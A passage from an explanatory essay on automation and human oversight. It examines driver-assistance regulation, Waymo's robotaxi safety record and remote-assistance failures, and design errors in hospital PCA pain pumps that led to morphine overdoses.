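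These measures help the driver know what is happening on the road and avoid losing time to long looks at a screen. The driver can also override the system at any moment. The regulation does much less about drivers who expect the car to brake when it won't. It forbids manufacturers to describe their systems misleadingly, but Volvo's volunteers had training far more explicit than any advertisement, and more than a quarter of those trained still crashed. The regulation also doesn't give drivers practice at emergency takeovers.

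Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, has graded assisted driving since 2020. It scores how well a car keeps the driver engaged and how well it assists, then counts only the lower score, so a manufacturer can't make up for weak driver monitoring by improving the steering. In 2020 the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement. Euro NCAP also tests how cars respond when the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal a stationary one, the situation that Volvo's volunteers had trouble with.

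Cars get a higher engagement score if they help drivers know what is happening. A car that brakes for the hidden vehicle also protects a driver who is waiting for it to brake, and gives other drivers more time. But the tests measure the car's performance, so a high grade is not evidence that an ordinary owner has the skill to take over.

IIHS introduced its own ratings of partial automation in March 2024. Of the first 14 systems it assessed, it rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, and not operate when the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off emergency braking. BlueCruise did not meet the last requirement.

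IIHS also wants drivers to be able to make small steering corrections without switching off the automatic steering. This makes it easier to change what the car is doing, and drivers who do it regularly stay in practice. Of these schemes, the IIHS ratings come closest to the active role that Victor and colleagues recommended. But someone who steers gently through every bend may still expect the car to stop for a rubbish bag. The ratings assess design features, so they don't show whether highly rated systems have fewer crashes.

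China tightened its rules after the Xiaomi crash. In April 2025 the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it proposed to start in 2027. The standard would require cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes and lock out drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The systems would also have to pass tests on tracks and public roads.

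Like the UN regulation, the draft would mainly improve drivers' knowledge of the road. The advertising rule might also correct some buyers' expectations before they drive the car. Neither would give a driver much more time when a car travelling at 116 km/h detects a barrier. The performance tests could give drivers more time if they made systems detect obstacles earlier or slow down sooner.

### When a Level 3 driver does not respond

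Level 3 cars come closer to the first option, because they must keep control for a while if the driver does nothing. UN Regulation 157 requires such a car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. After issuing a takeover request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

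On the curve calculated earlier for older drivers who were reading, ten seconds would be enough for about 99%. The rule therefore gives most people time to take over, and the car stops automatically if the slowest drivers do not. But somebody who has been watching a film for an hour still has to find out where the other cars are in those ten seconds, and may not have driven by hand for weeks.

If the driver still does not respond, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. This is much safer than driving on with nobody in charge, but the stopped car is an obstacle for everyone behind it, like the stationary cars in the two Ford crashes.

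## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A Level 4 car never requires the person inside to take over, so it can't crash because that person was asleep, drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading operator of such cars in the United States. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a company statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Nobody sits in the driver's seat, but people still affect what the cars do. Remote workers respond to requests for guidance from the cars, passengers can ask to stop, and police officers direct the cars with hand signals, as they do other traffic.

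### Crash rates without a driver

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a driver, up to January 2025, and compares their crashes with police-reported crashes on the same types of road in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes overall on each of three measures: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse. No type of crash was significantly more common. Waymo conducted the research itself, and one co-author, Trent Victor, had earlier led Volvo's track experiments.

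*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent check by researchers at IIHS, is still a preprint. Companies have had to report far more minor collisions to NHTSA than drivers report to the police, so the researchers read the companies' account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. About 22% of the crashes met or might have met that standard. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles.

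| Study | Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | Airbag deployment, between vehicles at intersections | 91% lower | 76% to 98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | All crashes a person would report | 68% lower | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% |
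| Teoh and colleagues | Single vehicle | 85% lower | 60% to 94% |

Waymo also publishes a running comparison, which reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026. It shows 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The injury result is close to the IIHS figure, but both depend on mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied.

Company crash reports can mislead researchers. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of these that way, because its output tended to follow the company's version of events.

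The IIHS study can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or roughly one every 45 million miles. At that rate, the number to expect in Waymo's mileage was:

50 ÷ 45 = 1.1

Waymo had none, but human drivers covering the same distance would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

Another difficulty is that about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes that caused or may have caused an injury, compared with six of the 31 empty cars. If crashes involving empty cars had hurt people as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. By this rough calculation, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about 74% below that of human drivers.

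The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis can reasonably compare them with that average, because those people are on its roads. But a car that beats the average may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

Waymo's 68% reduction is impressive, given that IIHS found no convincing safety benefit from adding partial automation to ordinary cars. Removing the supervising driver may explain part of the difference, but Waymo's cars also have more sensors, operate in a few chosen areas and belong to a company that maintains them. Waymo's crash rates measure the cars and their remote staff together, just as Tesla's figures measure the car and its supervising driver.

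All three comparisons exclude freeways and count only collisions. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that collision counts leave out cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles.

### What a remote worker can do

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a row of cones and its software can't determine which side to pass. The car stops and sends a question to a remote centre with images from its cameras. A worker answers the question or suggests a path around the cones. The software checks the response against the car's sensor data, then determines whether to move. The car does all the steering and braking, and it can reject a path that would lead into an obstacle.

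Remote driving is a different job, in which a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time. Any delay in the connection adds to that person's reaction time. If the images take a quarter of a second to arrive and the command takes another quarter of a second to return, a car at 45 mph (20 metres a second) travels this far before it begins to respond:

20 × 0.5 = 10 metres

At 8 mph a car travels less than 2 metres during the delay, so remote driving is much less risky at walking or jogging pace. The delay hardly matters when the car is stopped and waiting for an answer, although a lost connection could leave it blocking the road.

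Companies need far fewer remote assistants than cars. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' taxi company Cruise, said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that one worker covered 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of those assistants worked in the Philippines.

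By Cruise's upper figures, a worker with 20 cars would be busy 80% of the time on average. If the cars needed help at random, two or more would need it at once about 19% of the time, and at least one would have to wait. Letting any worker help any car shortens these waits, as long as the cars don't all run into trouble at the same time.

Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a remote assistant needs time to understand the situation, but may have only a few images to judge from while the car blocks traffic.

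Federal crash records don't show how much these workers contribute to crashes. NHTSA's database has a category for remote operators, but Teoh and colleagues note that it does not separate people who drove the car from people who only advised it. Cruise used that category for its driverless crashes, but Waymo, which also uses remote assistance, entered "none".

### The pedestrian under a Cruise car

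On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to clear the road, dragging the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet.

The software was at fault, since no remote worker had told the car to move. A human driver would very probably have seen the woman disappear in front of the bonnet and kept the car still. Bystanders might have realised that she was trapped, but they had only seconds and no way to stop the car.

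Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, but a car that has hit a person should stay where it is until somebody has checked. A remote worker could do that through the car's cameras. Cruise recalled its cars that November to make them stay put after more types of crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere that month, and General Motors later closed the taxi business.

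### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. These signals let a bus driver control the surrounding traffic while children cross. Between May and November 2025, Waymo's cars six times passed an Atlanta school bus that was showing these signals, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Nobody reported an injury in either city.

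Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the recall filing, in which the company explained that a car could stop for a bus, calculate that it might be in the way, and then drive on. The software had detected the bus but followed the rule about not obstructing it when the car should have stayed stopped.

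Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin district recorded a 20th violation after the update. The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Pausing service at those times would have protected the children even before anyone knew why the software failed.

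The NTSB began its own investigation in early 2026. According to its preliminary findings, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus that January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arm was still out.

In that case, the immediate mistake was the remote worker's, and the car would have done better without human help. But Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer could send a correctly stopped car past a bus. Driving on could kill a child, and waiting an extra minute does little harm. Waymo could require a second worker to agree before the car moves, or keep the car stationary whenever its sensors still detect flashing lights.

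In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company reported that the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Later updates may have worked where the first one failed. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation, so a better test would compare how often Waymo cars and human drivers pass the stopped buses they encounter.

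### When the traffic lights went out

A large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by its account they passed thousands of dark signals that day without trouble. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

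Invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 40 assistants are free when 300 cars send questions at about the same time, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The workers need this long to clear the queue:

300 × 30 ÷ 40 = 225 seconds

The last car therefore blocks its lane for almost four minutes, and it may send another question at the next dark signal.

The cars could stall without any worker making a mistake. Waymo had enough staff for scattered problems, but the power cut gave much of its San Francisco fleet the same problem at once. Waymo could hire more assistants, but they would have little to do on most days. It said it would give the cars information about the outage so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Adding automation seems the better choice here, because the cars usually handled the intersections correctly and many of their questions to staff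 were probably unnecessary.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla lets remote staff drive its taxis at low speed when the software can't continue. It has reported to NHTSA at least two crashes in Austin in which the automated system couldn't proceed and a remote operator was driving when the car hit a fixed object at low speed. The operator, the camera view or the connection could have caused the crashes, and a crash report alone isn't enough to determine which did.

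These crashes did little harm, and there are far too few of them to compare the safety of remote driving with that of remote assistance. But remote driving removes a safeguard. When staff only advise the car, its software can reject a suggestion that would send it into a fence.

Tesla designed its newest taxi, the Cybercab, without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger or police officer can't get in and drive it. NHTSA opened an investigation one day after the Cybercab launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

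### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and another seven near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo suspended its freeway service and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software failed to recognise the zones or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". For example, a car may swerve to avoid a merging lorry and enter a lane closed for roadworks.

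The cars returned to freeways in July with new software. They had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall, which covered 4,488 cars, and it kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo said none of these incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

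Remote assistance is a poor safeguard against this kind of failure. A car requests help only when its software detects a problem, so it won't request help if the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one. A car travelling at freeway speed could also pass a group of workers before a remote assistant understood the situation.

Passengers may recognise a danger that the car does not respond to. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling to San Francisco in May when their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade said he saw the construction signs and lights and thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and entered a residential neighbourhood. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40.

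Slade knew what was happening but could not steer or brake. Waymo's passengers can press a button to request a stop, but the car's software determines where it pulls over. An emergency brake would give passengers more control, but it would also let a frightened or drunk passenger stop a taxi in a live freeway lane.

### Police signals

Police officers have the same problem from outside the car. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan didn't know the manoeuvre when he first saw it, but he could guess he was supposed to stay behind.

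When a Waymo tried to get past patrol cars, an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block the car with their own, and the Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. The software had failed to treat the patrol cars as an instruction to slow down. The officers could see what the car was doing but could change it only by risking a collision.

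In an earlier crash, on 8 May 2026, a Waymo obeyed a hand signal to stop from one of the officers directing traffic at an intersection. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A human driver would normally assume that the order to stop still applied. Uber's software had made a similar error in 2018, when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. In both cases, the software stopped using information it still needed.

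The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November. The update may well fix the sequence of events that caused the crash. The school-bus and construction-zone updates are good reasons to wait for road data before assuming that the hand-signal update also fixes related sequences.

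### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It cited the traffic break and an incident the day before the break, when three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department as calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present.

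The ban is compatible with Waymo's low crash rates, which come from surface streets. A rare mistake in a construction zone could kill several people, so the DMV had good reason to act before anyone was hurt. Without figures for Waymo's freeway mileage and for how often human drivers enter closed lanes, nobody can say whether its cars make this mistake more often than people do. But the cars in a fleet share software, and three of them made the same mistake at the same closure.

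California had adopted rules in April that let the DMV restrict part of a company's service instead of suspending all of it. Waymo could therefore keep running on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. It voluntarily stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who do the job that Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe.

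## Pain pumps given the wrong drug concentration

The pain pump that most American hospitals used in 2000 could not detect the strength of the drug inside it, so it could not check the concentration a nurse entered. A Waymo, by contrast, can use its own sensors to check a path that a remote worker suggests.

### A death after a Caesarean section

A healthy 19-year-old woman gave birth by Caesarean section. About two hours later, her anaesthetist ordered morphine through an Abbott Lifecare 4100 pump, with a demand dose of 2 mg, a lockout interval of six minutes and a four-hour limit of 30 mg. The hospital normally stocked 1 mg/mL and 5 mg/mL morphine cassettes, but no 1 mg/mL cassette was available, so the nurse loaded a 5 mg/mL one.

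When the patient reached the ward, another nurse reviewed the settings and found 2 mg, six minutes and 30 mg, as ordered. She did not check the concentration setting, and she had no key to open the pump and look at the cassette. The patient later complained of itching, a common side effect of morphine, and received two doses of an antihistamine. She was alert six hours after the birth.

Later that evening, a nurse found her snoring loudly and could not wake her. The pump's display showed 20 mg of morphine delivered so far. The patient was taking 20 breaths a minute. Although her heart rate was 123, the nurse considered her vital signs normal and did nothing further. Half an hour later the patient had no pulse. She died 7.5 hours after the infusion began.

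Researchers obtained the medical records, the autopsy report and interviews from a criminal investigation through a freedom-of-information request. They concluded that the nurse had probably programmed the pump for 1 mg/mL. At that setting, the pump would deliver a 2 mg dose as:

2 mg ÷ 1 mg/mL = 2 mL

But 2 mL of the solution in the cassette contained:

2 mL × 5 mg/mL = 10 mg

The error multiplied every amount by five.

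| | On the display | Actually in the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Demand dose | 2 mg | 10 mg |
| Four-hour limit | 30 mg | 150 mg |
| Total about an hour before she died | 20 mg | 100 mg |

The best evidence that the nurse entered the wrong concentration is the volume of liquid left in the cassette. It originally held 30 mL, and 7 mL remained at the autopsy, so 23 mL was gone. If the nurse had entered the correct concentration, the 20 mg shown on the display would have used only 4 mL. With 1 mg/mL entered, it would have used 20 mL, which is close to the amount missing.

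The researchers estimated that the patient had received 100 to 115 mg. A laboratory measured the remaining solution at 3.8 mg/mL, which would put the total closer to 87 mg. Whichever figure is correct, her blood contained a toxic concentration of morphine.

The error could not be confirmed from the pump's memory, which stored only the last 200 events. The hospital had kept using the pump after the death, and the record was no longer available. Tests of 75 of the hospital's 76 pumps found no fault that could have caused an overdose, but nobody could find the remaining pump. Tampering, or the drugs the patient received during surgery, might also have contributed. A programming error is still the simplest explanation for the fivefold discrepancy.

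The nurse who programmed the pump said she had set up such pumps at least 50 times a year since 1996 without any problems, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

### Why everything looked normal

The patient had no way to tell that each dose contained 10 mg of morphine instead of 2 mg, since morphine is supposed to relieve pain and often makes people sleepy. She hadn't pressed the button recklessly either. The missing 23 mL amounts to 11 or 12 doses in more than seven hours, while the settings would have let her take 15 doses in 84 minutes and empty the cassette. Drowsy patients tend to stop pressing, but this protects them less when each press delivers five times the intended dose.

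The ward nurse compared the display with the doctor's order, and they matched. They would have matched regardless of the drug concentration in the cassette, because the pump calculated its totals from the concentration someone had entered. The four-hour limit failed for the same reason.

The evidence of the error was in the label on the cassette, the volume of liquid that had gone and the patient's condition, not on the pump's display. The lock that stopped people from tampering with the drug also made it harder for the ward nurse to read the label. A nurse who can't wake a patient on morphine should be alarmed whatever the pump displays, but a displayed total of only 20 mg probably made it easier to believe that the patient was just asleep.

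Drug Topics' *USP Drug Safety Review* describes a nurse who, while clearing a room, noticed that the volume of morphine left in a bag did not match the pump's figures. Someone had entered a concentration of 1 mg/mL for a 0.1 mg/mL solution, so the patient had received a tenth of the recorded dose.

Nurses in Hamilton, Ontario, noticed a wrong concentration setting in time but did not work out its consequences. Two nurses set up the same model of Abbott pump for a 43-year-old woman after back surgery and entered 0.5 mg/mL instead of 5 mg/mL. They also connected the tubing wrongly, so much of the morphine probably flowed into an empty antibiotic bag instead of the patient. The syringe ran out after 90 minutes. A third nurse suspected the concentration setting, and one of the original two corrected it. The patient was awake and still in pain, and nobody asked where about 150 mg of morphine had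 gone.

Later that day, a fourth nurse fixed the tubing and flushed the line. The patient became drowsy and stopped breathing. An anaesthetist on a routine round found her, and she recovered fully. The corrected setting had made the display accurate for new doses, but staff still had no record of the morphine that had collected in the bag.

### How many patients died

The researchers who studied the Caesarean case also searched the literature and the incident database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found five to eight deaths, including that case, attributed to user error with the same system. The number is uncertain because some of the anonymous reports may describe the same death. All the deaths involved the concentration setting.

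Hospitals report only a small share of incidents. Earlier studies had put the reporting rate for adverse events between 1.2% and 7.7%, so the researchers scaled up the count:

5 ÷ 0.077 = 65 deaths

8 ÷ 0.012 = 667 deaths

They divided these totals by the 22 million patients who, according to Abbott, had used the pump since 1988. This gave a risk of death from a programming error of between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000. For comparison, they put the risk of death from general anaesthesia at 1 in 200,000 to 300,000.

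The reporting rates are the weakest part of this estimate, because they cover adverse events in general, and a hospital is surely more likely to report a death than a rash. If hospitals had reported half of these deaths, the true total would be only 10 to 16. The researchers thought the real number was probably higher than their estimates, because hospitals in many countries used the pump but the database was American. Staff may also have blamed some overdoses on the patient's illness. The calculation establishes that a risk too small for any one hospital to notice could still have killed dozens of people.

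### The dispute over the design

The textbook *Acute Pain Management* repeats the estimate and credits it to Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues. Vicente works in human factors engineering, the design of equipment around what people can reliably do. He had already publicly criticized the pump in *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety* (Vicente, 2000), objecting to the number it displayed first when a nurse began to set the concentration.

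That number depended on the pump's mode. *Warning issued for infusion pump* describes the modes in reporting an alert from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation. Abbott shipped the pump set to offer morphine at 1 mg/mL, then 5, then 0.5, and the nurse answered yes or no to each. A nurse who had a 5 mg/mL cassette but accepted 1 mg/mL would make the same error that the researchers inferred in the Caesarean case.

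In another mode, meant for any painkiller, the screen started at 0.1 mg/mL and the nurse changed the value with arrow keys. Some nurses misread 0.1 as 1, and others pressed "enter" out of habit. If the morphine was 1 mg/mL, accepting 0.1 caused a tenfold overdose. Staff could also use this mode without knowing it if the pump was rented or a technician had changed the mode during servicing.

A low starting value for the drug concentration makes the most dangerous mistake the easiest one to make, although it may look cautious. If the concentration entered is too low, the patient gets an overdose and may become too sleepy to complain. A patient left in pain because the entry was too high is likely to call a nurse.

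One defence of the pump was that nurses had to press a button to accept the concentration, so they must have looked at it. Vicente replied that pressing a button does not prove what someone has looked at or thought about. He argued that training could not make up for poor design, because well-trained and attentive people still make mistakes.

Vicente and his colleagues, notably Laura Lin, had been studying the Lifecare 4100 since 1992. They had designed an interface with fewer steps, clearer labels, easier ways to correct errors and an overview of where the nurse was in the programming sequence. Twelve student nurses performed six programming tasks on a computer prototype of the new interface and six on a simulation of the old one. They worked significantly faster, made fewer errors and reported a lower mental workload with the new interface.

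The result for errors was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The usual two-sided test gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a difference that large, above the conventional 5% threshold. A later laboratory study suggested that redesigning the interface could virtually eliminate concentration errors, but neither experiment tracked the new design's use in hospitals.

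Abbott asked Anthony Andre, a human factors consultant, to respond. In *Human Factors Consultant Rebuts PCA Pump Danger Charges*, Andre (2000) agreed that pressing a button doesn't prove that a nurse is paying attention, but used this point against Vicente's argument. He argued that a nurse who can absent-mindedly accept a wrong number can also absent-mindedly enter one, such as 0.5 instead of 5, and that no starting value prevents this.

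Andre also warned against reversing the order in which the pump offered concentrations. Nurses using 5 mg/mL cassettes had learned to reject the first option and accept the second, and after the change that habit would select 1 mg/mL. As an invented example, suppose nurses load these cassettes 10,000 times. If they wrongly accepted the first option once in every 1,000 loads, the old order would cause 10 overdoses. If one nurse in 100 kept the old habit after the change, the new order would cause 100.

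That is a good argument against reversing the list on a pump people already know, at least until new habits form. It is much weaker against a pump that starts with no concentration and won't run until someone enters one, because pressing "enter" out of habit would do nothing. Andre thought clinicians were as likely to enter a wrong number as to accept one by mistake, but he had no error rates for either. He cited two cases in which a clinician entered a concentration ten times too low, but accepting 0.1 mg/mL for a 1 mg/mL solution produces the same error.

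In *Patients Perceived Still at Risk with PCA Pumps*, Vicente (2000) wrote that Andre had failed to mention his own earlier paid work for Abbott. Vicente also denied proposing a quick fix, saying that his group had learned of the deaths only after publishing its redesign and had not tested a solution to the problem behind them. Andre's past work for Abbott is a reason to read him carefully, but it doesn't affect his argument about habit.

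Vicente's complaint about Abbott's response is harder to answer. The company began developing a new pump in 1996, the year ISMP first raised concerns about the old one. As far as Vicente knew, by late 2000 it had not recalled the old pump or written to warn hospitals how the deaths were happening. Whatever the right long-term design was, Abbott could have sent a letter at little cost, telling nurses to check the first number on the screen.

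### Settings left over from earlier use

Other pumps also filled in numbers that nurses could accept by mistake. *Misprogram a PCA Pump?* (Grissinger, 2008) describes two nurses who misprogrammed a Deltec CADD-Prizm pump. One patient died and another recovered. The paper attributes the accidents to a combination of problems, including the pump's automatic return to a previous setting.

The order called for fentanyl, a much more potent opioid than morphine, at 50 micrograms per millilitre. Nurses could give extra doses of 20 micrograms every five minutes, up to three times. If the pump were still set to 10 micrograms per millilitre, each extra dose would contain 100 micrograms instead of 20, and the patient could receive 300 micrograms in about ten minutes instead of 60. Children's Minnesota (2014) reported a separate overdose involving the same two concentrations, which staff noticed only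 when the patient became lethargic and began to breathe slowly.

Keeping the old settings makes sense when a nurse is changing the syringe for the same patient, because retyping every number creates more chances for error. For a new patient or a new drug, the old number is a guess, and a pump that fills it in is slightly over-automated because it has no information about the correct value.

A pump's display can mislead even a nurse who types the right concentration. The safety alert *Decimal point display issue with Abbott APM II pump* (2003) concerned a pump that did not show decimal points for concentrations in micrograms per millilitre, so a nurse who entered 12.5 saw 125.

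### What the error reports can measure

The largest collection of PCA errors comes from a study led by Rodney Hicks of Texas Tech University. *Study shows PCA results in more medication errors* (2009) reports that it covered more than 9,500 errors in the United States over five years. Of these, 6.5% harmed patients, compared with 1.5% of medication errors generally. Most involved the wrong dose or the wrong drug. One patient received several 10 mg doses instead of 1 mg doses because someone had programmed the pump incorrectly.

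The comparison doesn't show that pumps are more dangerous than injections by nurses. Opioids can stop a patient's breathing however they are given, while medication errors in general include many late or missed doses of much safer drugs. A fairer comparison would be between PCA errors and errors with opioids that nurses inject.

The study counted reports, so it can't show how often errors happen. Wong, writing in The Hospitalist, applied a rule of thumb that each reported event stands for 300 to 1,000 unreported ones, and arrived at 600,000 to 2 million PCA errors a year. Abbott's figures provide a rough check. The company counted 22 million patients in 12 years and claimed about three-quarters of American PCA use, which implies at most about this many American patients a year:

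22 million ÷ 12 ÷ 0.75 = 2.4 million

Wong's range would mean that errors affected between a quarter and four-fifths of all patients, which is hard to believe unless "error" includes many trivial mistakes.

A study with a known number of patients found far fewer errors. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites records of 82,698 children who had surgery. Errors related to the PCA device affected 155 of them, or about 1 in 530, and most involved misprogramming. Roughly 63% of the affected children had an adverse outcome, ranging from itching and nausea to slowed breathing. Records miss errors that nobody noticed, so the true rate was probably higher.

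The FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers* supports Vicente's general point about design. The agency received more than 56,000 reports about infusion pumps of all kinds between 2005 and 2009, and about 1% of them involved deaths. It found problems that appeared to result from faulty design, and it listed human factors among the most frequent problems.

### Letting the pump read the label

Vicente and Abbott agreed on one remedy, a pump that would read a barcode on each prefilled syringe and load the drug and concentration automatically. *Abbott Addresses Medication Errors Through Advanced PCA Technology* (McLeskey, 2000) announced such a pump. McLeskey, a doctor who worked for Abbott, acknowledged that programming this information by hand had been "a critical source of medication error". Vicente thought the barcode could eliminate such errors.

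The barcode takes a task away from the nurse but gives her better control of the pump. Typing in the concentration never gave her a useful choice, because only one answer was correct and it was already on the label. With the correct concentration loaded, the display shows the dose the patient is getting, and she can adjust the dose knowing what the change will do. The Lifecare 4100 had too little automation on this point, because it automated the calculation but left a person to copy in the concentration that the calculation depended on.

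McLeskey described a product that Abbott was about to sell and gave no test results. The case for barcodes rests mainly on reasoning, which is strong here because barcodes remove the step involved in all the deaths the researchers found. Hospira's *Lifecare PCA Operating Manual* shows that a later version of the pump used barcoded vials. However, a barcode can't reveal that a vial contains the wrong solution or stop a nurse from entering a demand dose of 10 mg when the doctor ordered 1 mg.

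### Drug libraries and dose limits

Pump makers have tried to catch wrong doses with drug libraries, which are lists of acceptable concentrations and doses for each drug, stored in the pump. If a nurse enters a value outside a "soft" limit, the pump displays a warning that the nurse can override. If the value is outside a "hard" limit, the nurse has to change it.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* points out that a nurse may dismiss a soft "low concentration" alert because a low concentration sounds harmless, when the alert actually warns of an overdose. The newsletter instead recommends a hard minimum, which blocks concentrations below it. But in an ISMP survey reported by NursingCenter (2018), almost half of 600 respondents either didn't know whether their pumps had a hard minimum concentration or didn't understand the question.

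A hard minimum of 1 mg/mL for morphine would have stopped anyone from accepting 0.1 mg/mL. It would not have saved the 19-year-old, because 1 mg/mL was a normal concentration in her hospital and her prescribed dose was also acceptable. A drug library can reject an unusual concentration, but it can't detect when a normal one doesn't match the cassette in the pump.

A pump's hard limits can prevent overdoses, but staff can bypass them by not naming the drug. *Smart pumps and random safety audits in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that staff in one unit programmed 44,924 infusions in 2014 but named the drug in only 46% of them. In those 20,680 infusions, they tried to exceed a hard limit 532 times. The limits presumably prevented some overdoses, but nearly all the attempts involved fentanyl or the sedative midazolam, so some limits may have been too tight for the unit's usual practice.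 In the other 54% of infusions, the pump could not look up a limit because it had no drug name. None of these infusions was PCA, which uses a narrower range of drugs.

Drug libraries can also create new ways to make mistakes. PSQH's *Unintended Consequences of Smart Pumps* describes an intensive care nurse who, two months after an update, chose a fentanyl entry meant for anaesthetists, not knowing that the library had more than one entry for the drug. That entry used micrograms per kilogram per hour, while her unit used micrograms per hour. For a 70 kg patient, the same number would mean 70 times as much drug. The patient's ventilator alarm sounded soon afterwards, and the nurse stopped the pump before it caused lasting harm.

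### Stocking one strength and checking twice

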